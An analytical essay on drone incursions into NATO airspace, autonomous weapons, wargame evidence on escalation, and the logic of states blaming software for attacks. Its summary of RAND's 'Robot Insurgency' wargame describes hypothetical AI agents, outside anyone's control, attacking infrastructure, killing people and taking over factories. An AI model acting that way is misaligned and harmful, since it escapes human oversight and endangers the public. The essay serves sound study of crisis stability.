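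It is unclear how dangerous the drones were. The prosecutors said those recovered were decoys without explosives, while Klisz said even decoys carried some. In September 2026, Polish authorities recovered a Gerbera 2 with a live warhead near Jarosławiec on the Baltic coast, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Przenosił materiały wybuchowe. Ładunek rosyjskiego drona wysadzono na plaży* (2026). A pilot who meets a Gerbera therefore can't assume it is harmless.

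### Accident or provocation

UAS Vision's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion with Extra Fuel Tanks* reports that Russia's defence ministry said it had not intended to hit anything in Poland and that the drones could not fly that far. The claim about range became untenable once drones had landed in Polish farmers' fields, but the claim about intent could be literally true of unarmed decoys. Bryjka and Wójtowicz (2025), in *Russia Launches Drone and Disinformation Attack on Poland*, describe how Russian disinformation channels were meanwhile blaming Ukraine.

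Belarus offered a better explanation. Its chief of staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said that jamming by both sides had thrown the drones off course, and that his forces had shot some down and warned Poland that others were coming. Poland's chief of staff confirmed the warning.

The Polish government called the incursion an act of aggression and rejected the idea that it was an accident. Foreign minister Radosław Sikorski said that one or two drones might have malfunctioned, but not nineteen. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, and the risk consultant Justin Crump also thought the incursion was almost certainly deliberate because of its scale, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*.

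The number of drones is good evidence of intent only if accidents would have been independent. One jammer, or one wrong set of coordinates copied into many drones, can divert a whole group, just as one software fault can make a hundred boats fire. But the incursion lasted seven hours and the wrecks lay hundreds of kilometres apart, which doesn't fit a single fault well. *Russia's drone incursions* (2025), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that previous episodes had involved one or two drones. Three nights before the incursion, Russia had launched about 800 drones at Ukraine, its largest raid until then, and nothing comparable happened in Poland. A stricter comparison would use only raids on western Ukraine, where a small error can send a drone across the border.

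President Trump first wrote "Here we go!" The next day he told reporters that the incursion could have been a mistake, a guess similar to the one he had made about Iran's shootdown of an American drone in 2019. Tusk replied publicly that the incursion was not a mistake and that Poland knew it.

NATO acted without settling whether Russia had sent the drones deliberately. Polish and Dutch aircraft had shot down at least three drones during the night, before anyone could have known their purpose. Poland then requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened. The secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the assessment was still under way and that Russia's conduct was reckless whether or not it was intentional. From 13 September the alliance deployed a new mission, Eastern Sentry, according to h.ua's *Польща закрила справу щодо масового вторгнення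 російських дронів у вересні 2025 року* (2026). Extra fighters and air defences are useful against both a deliberate probe and badly navigated decoys, so the allies could agree on them while disagreeing about Russia's intent.

### What the Polish prosecutors found later

The prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they could not establish who had personally ordered and directed the attack. This does not clear Russia, because a criminal case needs a named person and the people who could have supplied a name were in Russia. Most of the file is secret, including the investigators' answer to whether Russia was testing Polish procedures or had let the drones stray. Rzeczpospolita reports that they lean towards a test that was also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

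Some early accounts of the damage were wrong. An AIM-9X missile from an allied F-35 hit a house in the village of Wyryki, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Its Dutch pilot had been aiming at a drone. Photographs of the wrecked house circulated worldwide, and the caption in Liang's article wrongly attributes the damage to debris from a Russian drone. Prosecutors decided that the pilot had acted lawfully, and Rzeczpospolita observes that the public will not learn whether the person or the equipment failed. That question remains open after a year even for an ally's missile, so it is unlikely to be easier to answer for a rival's drone.

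The case for a deliberate act is strong but circumstantial. Somebody in the Russian forces most likely sent at least some of the drones towards Poland on purpose. Nobody has shown publicly how high the decision went, and the wreckage would have been much the same whether a local commander exceeded his guidance or the Kremlin gave the order.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

Estonia has had about as many drones over its territory as Poland had that night, but they came from a friendly country. Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, according to figures from the defence minister, Martin Herem, published in Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Six fell on Estonian territory, one of them after hitting the chimney of the Auvere power station. The true number of entries may be higher, because Estonian radars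 detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

These were long-range attack drones headed for targets in north-western Russia. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, thought the early ones may have been bound for the port of Ust-Luga, near the Estonian border. People had set the drones' routes in advance, so Herem suggested that somebody may have set a route wrongly, the equipment may have failed, or Russian air defences may have damaged or misdirected the drone.

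Russian interference could involve jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals a drone uses to calculate its position, and the drone then drifts as its own sensors accumulate errors. Spoofing feeds the drone false signals, as the researchers did to the yacht in the Mediterranean. According to Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach*, some drones moved in straight lines over Estonia on one night of alerts and others did not, and the Estonian military took the irregular tracks as a sign of Russian countermeasures. A straight track doesn't rule out spoofing, since a drone can fly straight towards a false position.

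If jamming was the cause, it is still unclear whether Russia meant to send the drones into NATO airspace. United24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace* presents the diversions as a Russian strategy to undermine support for Ukraine. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, thinks such claims are probably exaggerated and that most of the drones simply made navigation errors under jamming. The foundation's explanation is more convincing, because Russia has an obvious reason to jam drones approaching its ports, and steering a drone precisely into Estonia would be much harder than making it miss its target.

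A case in Estonia shows how little an inquiry may establish. After a drone crashed there in August 2025, investigators had debris, explosive residue, and residents' recordings of the engine and the blast. They concluded that the drone was Ukrainian and found no sign that Estonia was the target, but could not determine its exact route or whose actions had brought it there. They closed the case that December, according to ComplexDiscovery.

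Herem nevertheless saw no reason to doubt Ukraine when it denied using Estonian airspace deliberately. He said the surviving parts had produced no evidence to the contrary, and 39 entries were few beside the thousands of drones that had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia. That is a good argument against Ukraine having used Estonia as a regular corridor, but it is less convincing against an occasional shortcut. On 11 November a drone entered Estonia near Krabi after flying over Lithuania and Latvia, and Herem had no confirmed explanation for it. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states during Ukrainian strikes that night, and that people in all three countries received warnings to take shelter.

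A drone can be dangerous to leave alone even when a government believes it has strayed. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on a training flight shot one down over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes it as probably Ukrainian and mentions heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time. A French jet shot down another over Latvia on 8 June, and Latvian authorities blamed Russian electronic warfare. Ukraine apologised to Estonia for the incursions. Latvia's government had collapsed in May over its response to stray drones that few people there regarded as hostile, according to People Daily's *Nato jet shoots down stray drone over Estonia*.

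Russia drew the opposite conclusion from the same flights. Its envoy to the OSCE, a European security organisation, said Estonia makes its airspace available for Ukrainian attacks, according to a Russian state news site (Николаев, 2026, *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии*). The envoy offered no proof in the article, but a Russian officer who saw drones arrive from the direction of Estonia would find the accusation easy to believe.

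### Russian strays, and objects that may not have been drones

Governments have not treated every Russian drone as a provocation. In September 2024 a Russian Shahed crashed in Latvia, and Latvian officials said at the time that it had not been aimed at their country. In July 2025 Gerberas entered Lithuania twice, one carrying explosives. OSW thinks all three drones were probably bound for Ukraine.

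Romania has had more practice with drone incursions than any other NATO member, since Russia often attacks Ukrainian ports just across the Danube. On 13 September 2025, three days after the incursion into Poland, a Russian drone flew over Romanian territory, for about 50 minutes by President Zelensky's account. Romanian F-16s followed it without firing. The government summoned the Russian ambassador and called the flight irresponsible, a milder charge than Poland's. It was facing a single drone near a battlefield, which could easily have been there by mistake. On 1 September 2026, hours after another large Russian attack on Ukraine, a resident found a damaged drone in Vaslui County, according to *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026). Vaslui borders Moldova, not Ukraine, so if the drone came from that attack, it had probably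 crossed a third country first.

Governments sometimes fail to establish where a drone came from, or even whether there was one. On 27 November 2026, Latvia sent up an interceptor drone after something crossed its eastern border, but the interceptor returned without identifying where the intruder had come from (Cole, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, 2026). Two weeks after the Polish incident, reports of flying objects closed Copenhagen Airport. The Danes were expecting Russian drones that month, as the American destroyer crews in the Gulf of Tonkin had been expecting torpedo boats, and Danish leaders did not rule out Russia. Police investigated for nine months and found no proof that the objects were drones (Unmanned Airspace, *Danish police find no proof of drones*, 2026).

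### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Unlike all of these, the Russian drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians, made part of the decision to attack. The drone, a Molniya, was flying in a group of about six. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, people had chosen a petrol station and left the drone to pick out an object there, most likely a propane tank.

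Ukrainian investigators based this account on the wreckage of that drone and of others used against the city. Journalists could check only some of it. Ukrainian officials showed them two other drones, which had failed to explode, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the published report. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the two unexploded drones contained its Jetson Orin module, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers operate worldwide.

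The findings say a good deal about the machine and much less about the people who sent it:

| What investigators found | What it indicates | What it leaves open about orders |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drones at the end | Who decided to send them without a link |
| Terrain images stored in the module | The drone could follow landmarks along a planned route | Who chose the petrol station |
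| Code for recognising objects such as propane tanks | What the software would treat as a target | Whether anyone weighed the danger to people nearby |
| A commercial computing module | The drone could process camera images on board | Whether the high command had approved the weapon or only a test unit had |

The pattern of attacks helps a little with the last column. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in the city since May, and they have come in waves. Local air defence officers told Kramer that the drones attacked pumps and tanks at petrol stations, and military recruitment centres. A unit that does this for two months has drones, launch crews and presumably the consent of some headquarters. It is still unclear why the unit picked petrol stations. Somebody may have wanted to hit civilian fuel supplies, or propane tanks may have been easy for the software to learn to recognise.

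Experts also describe the drone's independence differently. Ukrainian officers said that machines were deciding to strike, while Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist in Kharkiv, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions fit, because the software chose what to strike, but only from the objects at one petrol station.

Ukraine and Russia had been at war for years, so Ukraine did not need to ask whether Russia intended to attack. Ukraine publicised the wreckage but could hardly treat autonomy as the offence, because its recently dismissed defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, had said that Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

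### Evidence and existing relations

In both the Estonian inquiry into the 2025 crash and the Polish inquiry, investigators identified the drones and roughly traced them, but could not determine whose decision or mistake had brought them there. Estonia called its drone a stray, while Poland called its drones a provocation. Both governments reached these conclusions within days, months before the investigators finished.

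Evidence explains part of the difference. Klisz said that several hundred Russian drones were flying towards Poland that night. If there were 400, about 7 per cent came down in Poland, or thirty or so. Even if Ukraine sent only 2,000 drones past Estonia in 2026, the 39 that entered were about 2 per cent, spread over eight months of heavy jamming. These totals are rough, but the percentages are consistent with the other evidence, such as the spare fuel tanks over Poland and the apology from Kyiv.

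Existing relations account for much of the rest. Estonia accepted Ukraine's word about its routes because no fragment contradicted it, while Poland gave no such credit to Russia's denial. This difference isn't necessarily prejudice, because Ukraine depends on Estonian support and gains nothing by damaging an Estonian chimney, whereas Russia could learn a lot from watching Polish radars switch on. A government that ignored motives would lose useful information. But when the technical evidence is weak, as in the worked example of the patrol boat, a government's conclusion stays close to its initial belief, even if that belief was wrong. If a Russian drone had crossed three Baltic states in one night, as the Ukrainian one did on 11 November, few people there would have been content to leave it unexplained.

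Despite their hostile relations with Russia, Latvia and Estonia each gave it the benefit of the doubt where the facts supported it. Latvia judged the Shahed of 2024 to be a stray. TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia* reports that, after the August 2025 crash, the head of Estonian military intelligence said Russian jamming was protecting Russian sites and was not aimed at Estonia.

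Military responses depended much less than diplomatic ones on who owned the drone. NATO pilots shot down Russian drones over Poland and a probably Ukrainian one over Estonia, because explosives are dangerous regardless of who sent them.

Estonia's confidence also rested on the kind of drone involved. A drone that only follows a route has one intended destination, and if that is Ust-Luga, a crash in Estonia is almost certainly an accident. A drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia, trained to recognise fuel tanks, could drift over the border and find and attack fuel tanks there. Its owner could truthfully say that the intended target was Ust-Luga, even though Estonian investigators would find code in the wreckage instructing the drone to attack fuel tanks.

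## What wargames and experiments have found

Researchers can't rerun the Russian drone flights over Poland with pilots aboard to see whether Poland would have reacted differently, so they stage invented crises instead. In a wargame, people with relevant experience play commanders or ministers and decide what to do as a conflict develops. Researchers can run the same crisis several times, change one detail, and compare the decisions to see whether that detail made a difference.

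Wargames provide limited evidence of how governments would act in a real crisis. Players know that nobody will die, and they usually have an hour or two to make decisions that a government would have days to make. According to an article in War on the Rocks, wargames are normally run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and they bias players towards action in a way that real crises do not.

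### When machines answer first

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, drew lessons in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) from a wargame about autonomous forces. Players could choose how much their systems did without human approval, and they used different settings to signal resolve. Sacks (2023) explains the logic of this in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. Once a commander has switched a weapon to autonomous operation, humans no longer decide whether it fires if the other side crosses a preset line.

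A rival cannot see a software setting, so such a signal works only if the player announces the setting, the rival believes it, and the machine behaves as announced. Sacks imagines an uncrewed blockade programmed to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. He considers it most stable when the machines behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows what they will do. If the machines are unpredictable and the warning has not reached the fleet, both sides have to guess what the machines will do.

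RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if allies and adversaries judge drones differently. An ally may accept a squadron of drones as a fair replacement for a ship, while an adversary may assume that nobody will go to war over a drone.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in RAND's game. Two patrol boats set to return fire immediately could exchange several shots before either headquarters knew about the first. Both commanders would have chosen those settings deliberately, without intending a battle.

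RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. It lists this among the implications for deterrence, separately from the insights of the game, so it is better read as a forecast than as a result. Sacks, however, writes that recent wargames have demonstrated it, and he blames systems programmed to decide quickly and seize any opening. But if a game's designers make a simulated machine fast and opportunistic, its escalation partly reflects their assumptions. A game from 2020 is also a poor guide to how a current language model would interpret a conciliatory gesture.

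RAND calls its study exploratory. A single game can show that fast machines may worsen a conflict, but it can't show how often they would or whether human crews in the same positions would have done better.

### Losing an empty aircraft

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) came closer to a controlled trial. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, from enlisted soldiers to a colonel, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team played an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

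In the scenario, an American ally called Dakastan has a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunian forces shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace with a surface-to-air missile, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The teams' versions differed only in the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator, a remotely piloted drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died.

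| What the teams recommended | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or a show of force instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have wanted strikes anyway, the probability of all three being in the crewed version by chance would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Lin-Greenberg treats the games as case studies and does not base his argument on statistics.

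The discussions suggest why the teams differed. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, such as "Where do you bury the survivors?", and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Even so, all the teams talked mostly about future consequences, and the drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected that doing nothing would invite further attacks. One drone team wanted fighter escorts for later flights and threatened force if Katunia fired again.

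The crewed teams also held back. On one team, an officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites and another wanted no immediate strike. The team settled on hitting a single site from friendly airspace.

The two versions also differed in the price of the aircraft and in whether anyone died. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator just over $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned money. The deaths matter more, because players may have been reacting to the loss of four Americans and might have responded less strongly if the crew had survived. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a survey of 158 American officers. Some read that the pilot had died, and others that the enemy had captured him or that he had been rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they wanted a milder response to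 the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

Leaders have behaved similarly. After Iran shot down a $130 million American RQ-4 drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been aboard. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of one of its drones in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet the following month.

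The games have limits. The players were Americans with military experience, and elected leaders may care more about public opinion. Nobody played Katunia, so nobody answered the strikes or the show of force, and the results cover only the first response. Lin-Greenberg also expects a state to show less restraint if it keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them. In his games, Katunian forces always shot down the aircraft with an ordinary missile, so the teams did not have to judge a machine's decision to attack.

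### Uncrewed losses in a larger crisis

Two governments could probably cope with the loss of one Predator drone, but a crisis involving many armed drones at sea would be harder to manage. In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, simulated such a crisis to examine possible confidence-building measures. Jacquelyn Schneider of Hoover ran it with Tom Shugart. According to an attendee's account in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, the participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI companies.

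The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* adds that the American force included a carrier strike group, and that both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. The organisers divided the participants into groups and gave each a different set of measures that the two countries were assumed to have adopted before the crisis. Each group then worked out how events might unfold.

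*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) reports that scenario exercises indicate such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis. One side or both might set them aside because uncrewed systems would be too useful. CNAS describes these systems as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, meaning a step between a protest and an attack that kills people. A government could destroy a rival's drone to show that it was serious, and the rival could accept the loss. Shugart calls this a potential paradox, in which uncrewed systems lead to more clashes, some of them violent, yet help states back down.

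This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's result but adds little independent support for it. The participants were asked to imagine how a crisis would go, so the half-rung is an informed opinion about what governments would do, not an observation of how players behaved. They had also read-ahead access to a draft of Shugart's paper and spent part of the workshop discussing it. Founders Pledge, which paid for some of the project, describes the exercise as a stress test of the paper's ideas. An exercise can test ideas well without showing how much any particular measure changes behaviour.

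According to Breaking Defense, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed systems even if China refused to, because predictable machines on one side would at least reduce the number of accidents.

### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

A government may know who attacked but not how far the attacker relies on software to interpret events and recommend a response. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an experiment on this kind of uncertainty. CSIS ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security.

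They played Green State, which had nuclear weapons and an alliance with a smaller country, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple State, a rival nuclear power. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups that differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how its military and government used it to make decisions.

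Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent whatever the players did. The first round involved only a crisis, and players chose three responses from a menu of 24 that CSIS had graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (harshest). In the second, Purple fired missiles at a naval base and an airfield in Orange, killing four advisers from Green. By the third, Purple was attacking Green's own satellites, radars and airfields and threatening to use nuclear weapons.

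In the first round, the groups did not differ significantly in the average severity of their choices or in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures. CSIS did notice a difference in style. The informed group chose the mildest kind of signal ten times, compared with four times for the other group. Level 3 choices made up 36 per cent of the informed group's total and 60 per cent of the other group's. CSIS suggests that the informed players trusted Purple's systems to detect a faint signal, while the others used stronger moves to find out what Purple could do.

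The players also worried that Purple's AI-assisted warning system might misclassify additional surveillance aircraft near Purple as preparations to attack, but both groups recommended sending them anyway. Some players reasoned that software trained on past crises would rarely predict war, because few crises end in war.

The groups differed significantly only in the third round, when they chose how to respond to the attacks on Green itself. The informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out. The uninformed group chose a heavier conventional attack, which its members described as "escalating to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

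That result is suggestive but fragile. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and if AI knowledge had no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about one in four, assuming the comparisons are independent. The findings of no difference are also weaker than they sound. With about fifteen people in each group, an experiment has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as 25 per cent against 75 per cent, and will usually miss smaller ones.

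CSIS nevertheless concludes that its findings run against the view of AI as inherently escalatory, and tells the national security community to "stop worrying about Skynet". The experiment's design cannot support that conclusion because both groups faced a rival that used AI. It compared known AI with unknown AI rather than AI with no AI, and CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without it. Purple's attacks were also plainly deliberate, so the players never had to ask whether its government had decided to attack, even though they did not know how it reached its decisions.

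### Not knowing who attacked

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced a deeper uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025, each with a different group. The 50 participants included former deputy secretaries and serving officials, but about two-thirds were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. They played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

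The game opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide and had started to take over factories.

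During the first half, what the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Where this left China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | An enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | A desirable partner |
| An AI agent outside anyone's control | Cooperate quickly to lock down networks and stop it spreading | A necessary partner |

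The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. Mobilising against China would antagonise the country whose help the United States would most need if the culprit turned out to be a rogue AI. The neighbour in the patrol boat story faces a milder version of this problem. If a third country fed the boat false signals and the neighbour retaliates against the boat's owner, it will alienate the one government that could help it prove who sent them.

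The players said that uncertainty about whether further attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to identify what a government would need in such a crisis, and it did that well. It does not measure how much the uncertainty mattered, because no group knew the culprit from the start and RAND's analysts did not report how many players favoured each response. The analysts drew the main issues from notes of the discussions, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. The second half was also easier than a real crisis might be, because players received a firm answer within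 a week, whereas a government may get only the suspect's word that no human ordered the attack.

### Testing whether people believe in an accident

Lin-Greenberg's survey cannot show how officers would react if the patrol boat's owner said that the software fired by mistake, because the survey varied the aircraft and the pilot's fate but not the rival's explanation. Players in the RAND exercise took seriously the possibility that no state was responsible, but they heard it from their own side's intelligence services, which had less reason to lie than a suspect would.

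The same kind of survey could test the claim directly. Every respondent would read about the same shot at a coastguard ship. In one version the owner would blame a software fault, in another it would blame a lieutenant who had misunderstood his orders, and in a third it would say nothing. The lieutenant version is essential because people may distrust any excuse from a rival. If respondents rejected the software explanation more often than the lieutenant explanation, that would be evidence that autonomy itself makes a denial less believable.

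Such a survey would need more people than Lin-Greenberg had. With 158 officers divided equally between two versions, the survey would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in support for retaliation from 50 to 28 per cent. It would probably miss a smaller effect, which could still decide what a divided cabinet does. Respondents should also say separately whether they believe the explanation and how they would respond to it. Qatar's response to Araghchi in March suggests that a government may decline to discuss who gave an order and just demand that the attacks stop.

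### The machine as victim and the machine as attacker

Lin-Greenberg found that uncrewed losses calm a crisis, while RAND found that autonomous systems escalated one. Both can be right, because in Lin-Greenberg's games the government deciding how to respond has lost equipment, whereas in RAND's a government targeted by machines may have lost people and may not know why.

| Who attacked | Target with people aboard | Target with nobody aboard |
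|---|---|---|
| People | MC-12: all three teams wanted strikes | Predator: none of the four teams did |
| An autonomous system | The patrol boat fires on the coastguard ship | The patrol boat fires on another drone |

Lin-Greenberg's experiment fills the top row. The bottom row needs a study that keeps the target the same and changes only whether people or software attacked it, and none of the studies described here does that. RAND's 2020 game comes closest, but it was only one game, and the claim that people misread machines is still supported mostly by argument. The evidence for restraint after losing a drone is much better, since it includes random assignment, a separate survey and several real cases.

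That restraint comes from having lost nobody, so it does not extend to the patrol boat's shot merely because the boat has no crew. In the earlier worked example, the neighbour would retaliate against the crewed boat only if ignoring a real attack were more than 24 times as bad as punishing an accident. For the autonomous boat, the threshold is about 1.1. Ignoring an attack is less bad when the target had no crew, so if the autonomous boat sinks a survey drone, the neighbour might put the ratio at 0.5 and let the matter go. If the boat kills three coastguards and the ratio rises to 3, the neighbour will retaliate, though it would not if the crewed boat had killed them. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show that the danger comes from not knowing what the attacker meant.

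Restraint after drone losses may also make dangerous encounters more frequent. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less likely to grow into a wider conflict. A report by Boston University's Pardee School on his talk about the book describes this as moral hazard, because leaders use force more readily when they are not risking their own people.

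The argument works best for drones that cannot shoot back. Suppose the coastguard's captain has learned from earlier incidents that nobody retaliates for an attack on an empty boat, so he fires into the patrol boat's hull to drive it away. The boat is programmed to return fire when attacked, and its gun kills three of his crew. His government now has to decide how to respond to their deaths.

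## How a state can exploit the doubt, and what the law says

The patrol boat has now killed three coastguards, and its owner's government has to explain why. The government will say that the software fired without orders if nobody wanted the shot, and it can say the same if somebody did. A government can also exploit the machine before it fires, by warning its rival that the boat will shoot and that nobody can stop it.

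### Blaming the machine

An attack that the victim takes for an accident does as much damage as any other, but the attacker faces fewer consequences. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian-Turkish border that shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several prominent politicians. Russia says it does not know why the battery fired, but suspects the targeting software. Nobody outside Russia can check this. Turkey wants the United States to use force, but Washington would rather not, so the Russian explanation is useful to Washington whether or not it is true.

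Governments already tell such stories about crewed forces. If the BBC's sources are right, Russia did so in 2022, when it blamed a malfunction for a missile that its pilot had deliberately fired at a British aircraft. No publicly known case involves a government ordering an autonomous weapon to attack and then blaming the software, so the argument about machines rests on incentives. A government that blames software doesn't have to punish a captain, who may later give his own account. But someone still has to give the secret order, and the operators and engineers who know about it may talk.

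The trick works only while rivals believe it. Suppose the attack is worth B to the government that orders it, and retaliation would cost that government R. If the neighbour retaliates against a proportion s of claimed accidents, it pays to order an attack and call it an accident whenever

B > s × R

If the neighbour forgives every claimed accident, s is zero, and a government that would gain from an attack can escape retaliation by disguising it as an accident. To remove that incentive, the neighbour has to retaliate in at least a fraction B ÷ R of cases. If B is 2 and R is 10, that is one case in five. But because the neighbour can't tell disguised attacks from real accidents, it will also retaliate after one in five real accidents.

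The more willing a state is to believe that a neighbour's attack was an accident, the more false claims it will receive, and it will then trust such claims less. If there are ten real accidents and thirty attacks disguised as accidents in a year, a claim with no other evidence to support it has a one in four chance of being true, and a government that is telling the truth is believed no more than one that is lying.

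### Paying to be believed

An accident claim is easier to believe if the government making it also does something that a liar would find too expensive. Suppose the neighbour announces that it will retaliate after every incident unless the owner pays a price C. Ordering an attack and disguising it no longer pays if C is greater than B. A government that has suffered a real accident will still pay, provided C is less than R. The price therefore has to satisfy

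B < C < R

which in the example means anything between 2 and 10. In practice the neighbour has to guess B, and B may be large if the shot wrecked a peace conference. Money is also a weak test for a rich state. The United States could easily afford the $61.8 million it paid for the Iranian airliner.

Some steps are harder for a lying government to take than for an honest one. A government that thinks its boats may fire on strangers already has reason to recall them all, but one that ordered the attack would be giving up patrols that work as intended. Letting foreign engineers inspect the boat would reveal some of an honest government's military secrets, but it could expose a liar completely. In the Turkish scenario, Leys suggests that Washington could ask for both international inspections and a withdrawal of the batteries. Neither step is conclusive, because a government that needed only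 one attack loses little by withdrawing afterwards, and an honest one may refuse an inspection that would teach its rival how to defeat the rest of the fleet.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed treating some of these incidents as "war torts", for which a state owes compensation without accepting moral blame. Leys (2020), in *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, thinks this could make it easier for leaders to settle. But if every state had to pay for harm done by its weapons, whether or not it had intended the harm, paying would no longer be evidence of innocence, though it would still make a disguised attack more expensive.

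### Sending a boat that nobody can recall

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how a government can gain by giving up one of its own choices, a move he called commitment. A threat that nobody would sensibly carry out becomes believable once nobody can call it off. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve or crash.

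Panter points out that a vessel its owner cannot recall or control after launch would suit this strategy very well. A state could send such vessels to run a blockade and leave the other side to decide whether to fire first. The patrol boat's owner could do something similar at the shoal by ordering the boat to hold its position against anyone who approaches, announcing the order, and switching off the radio.

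The neighbour has to believe that the radio is really off. Let r be the probability it gives to the boat being beyond recall, and suppose that the owner of a boat that could still be recalled would back down if challenged. If giving way costs the neighbour Y, winning is worth G, and a fight costs F, the neighbour does better to give way when

r > (G + Y) ÷ (G + F)

If G and Y are both 1 and a fight would mean a loss of 10, the neighbour should give way when it thinks there is more than an 18 per cent chance that the boat cannot be recalled. This threshold rises to 67 per cent if the loss is only 2, and falls to 0.2 per cent if a fight means nuclear war and the loss is 1,000. A doubtful claim that the boat cannot be recalled may therefore be enough when a collision would be catastrophic, but the owner of a single patrol boat needs a fairly convincing one.

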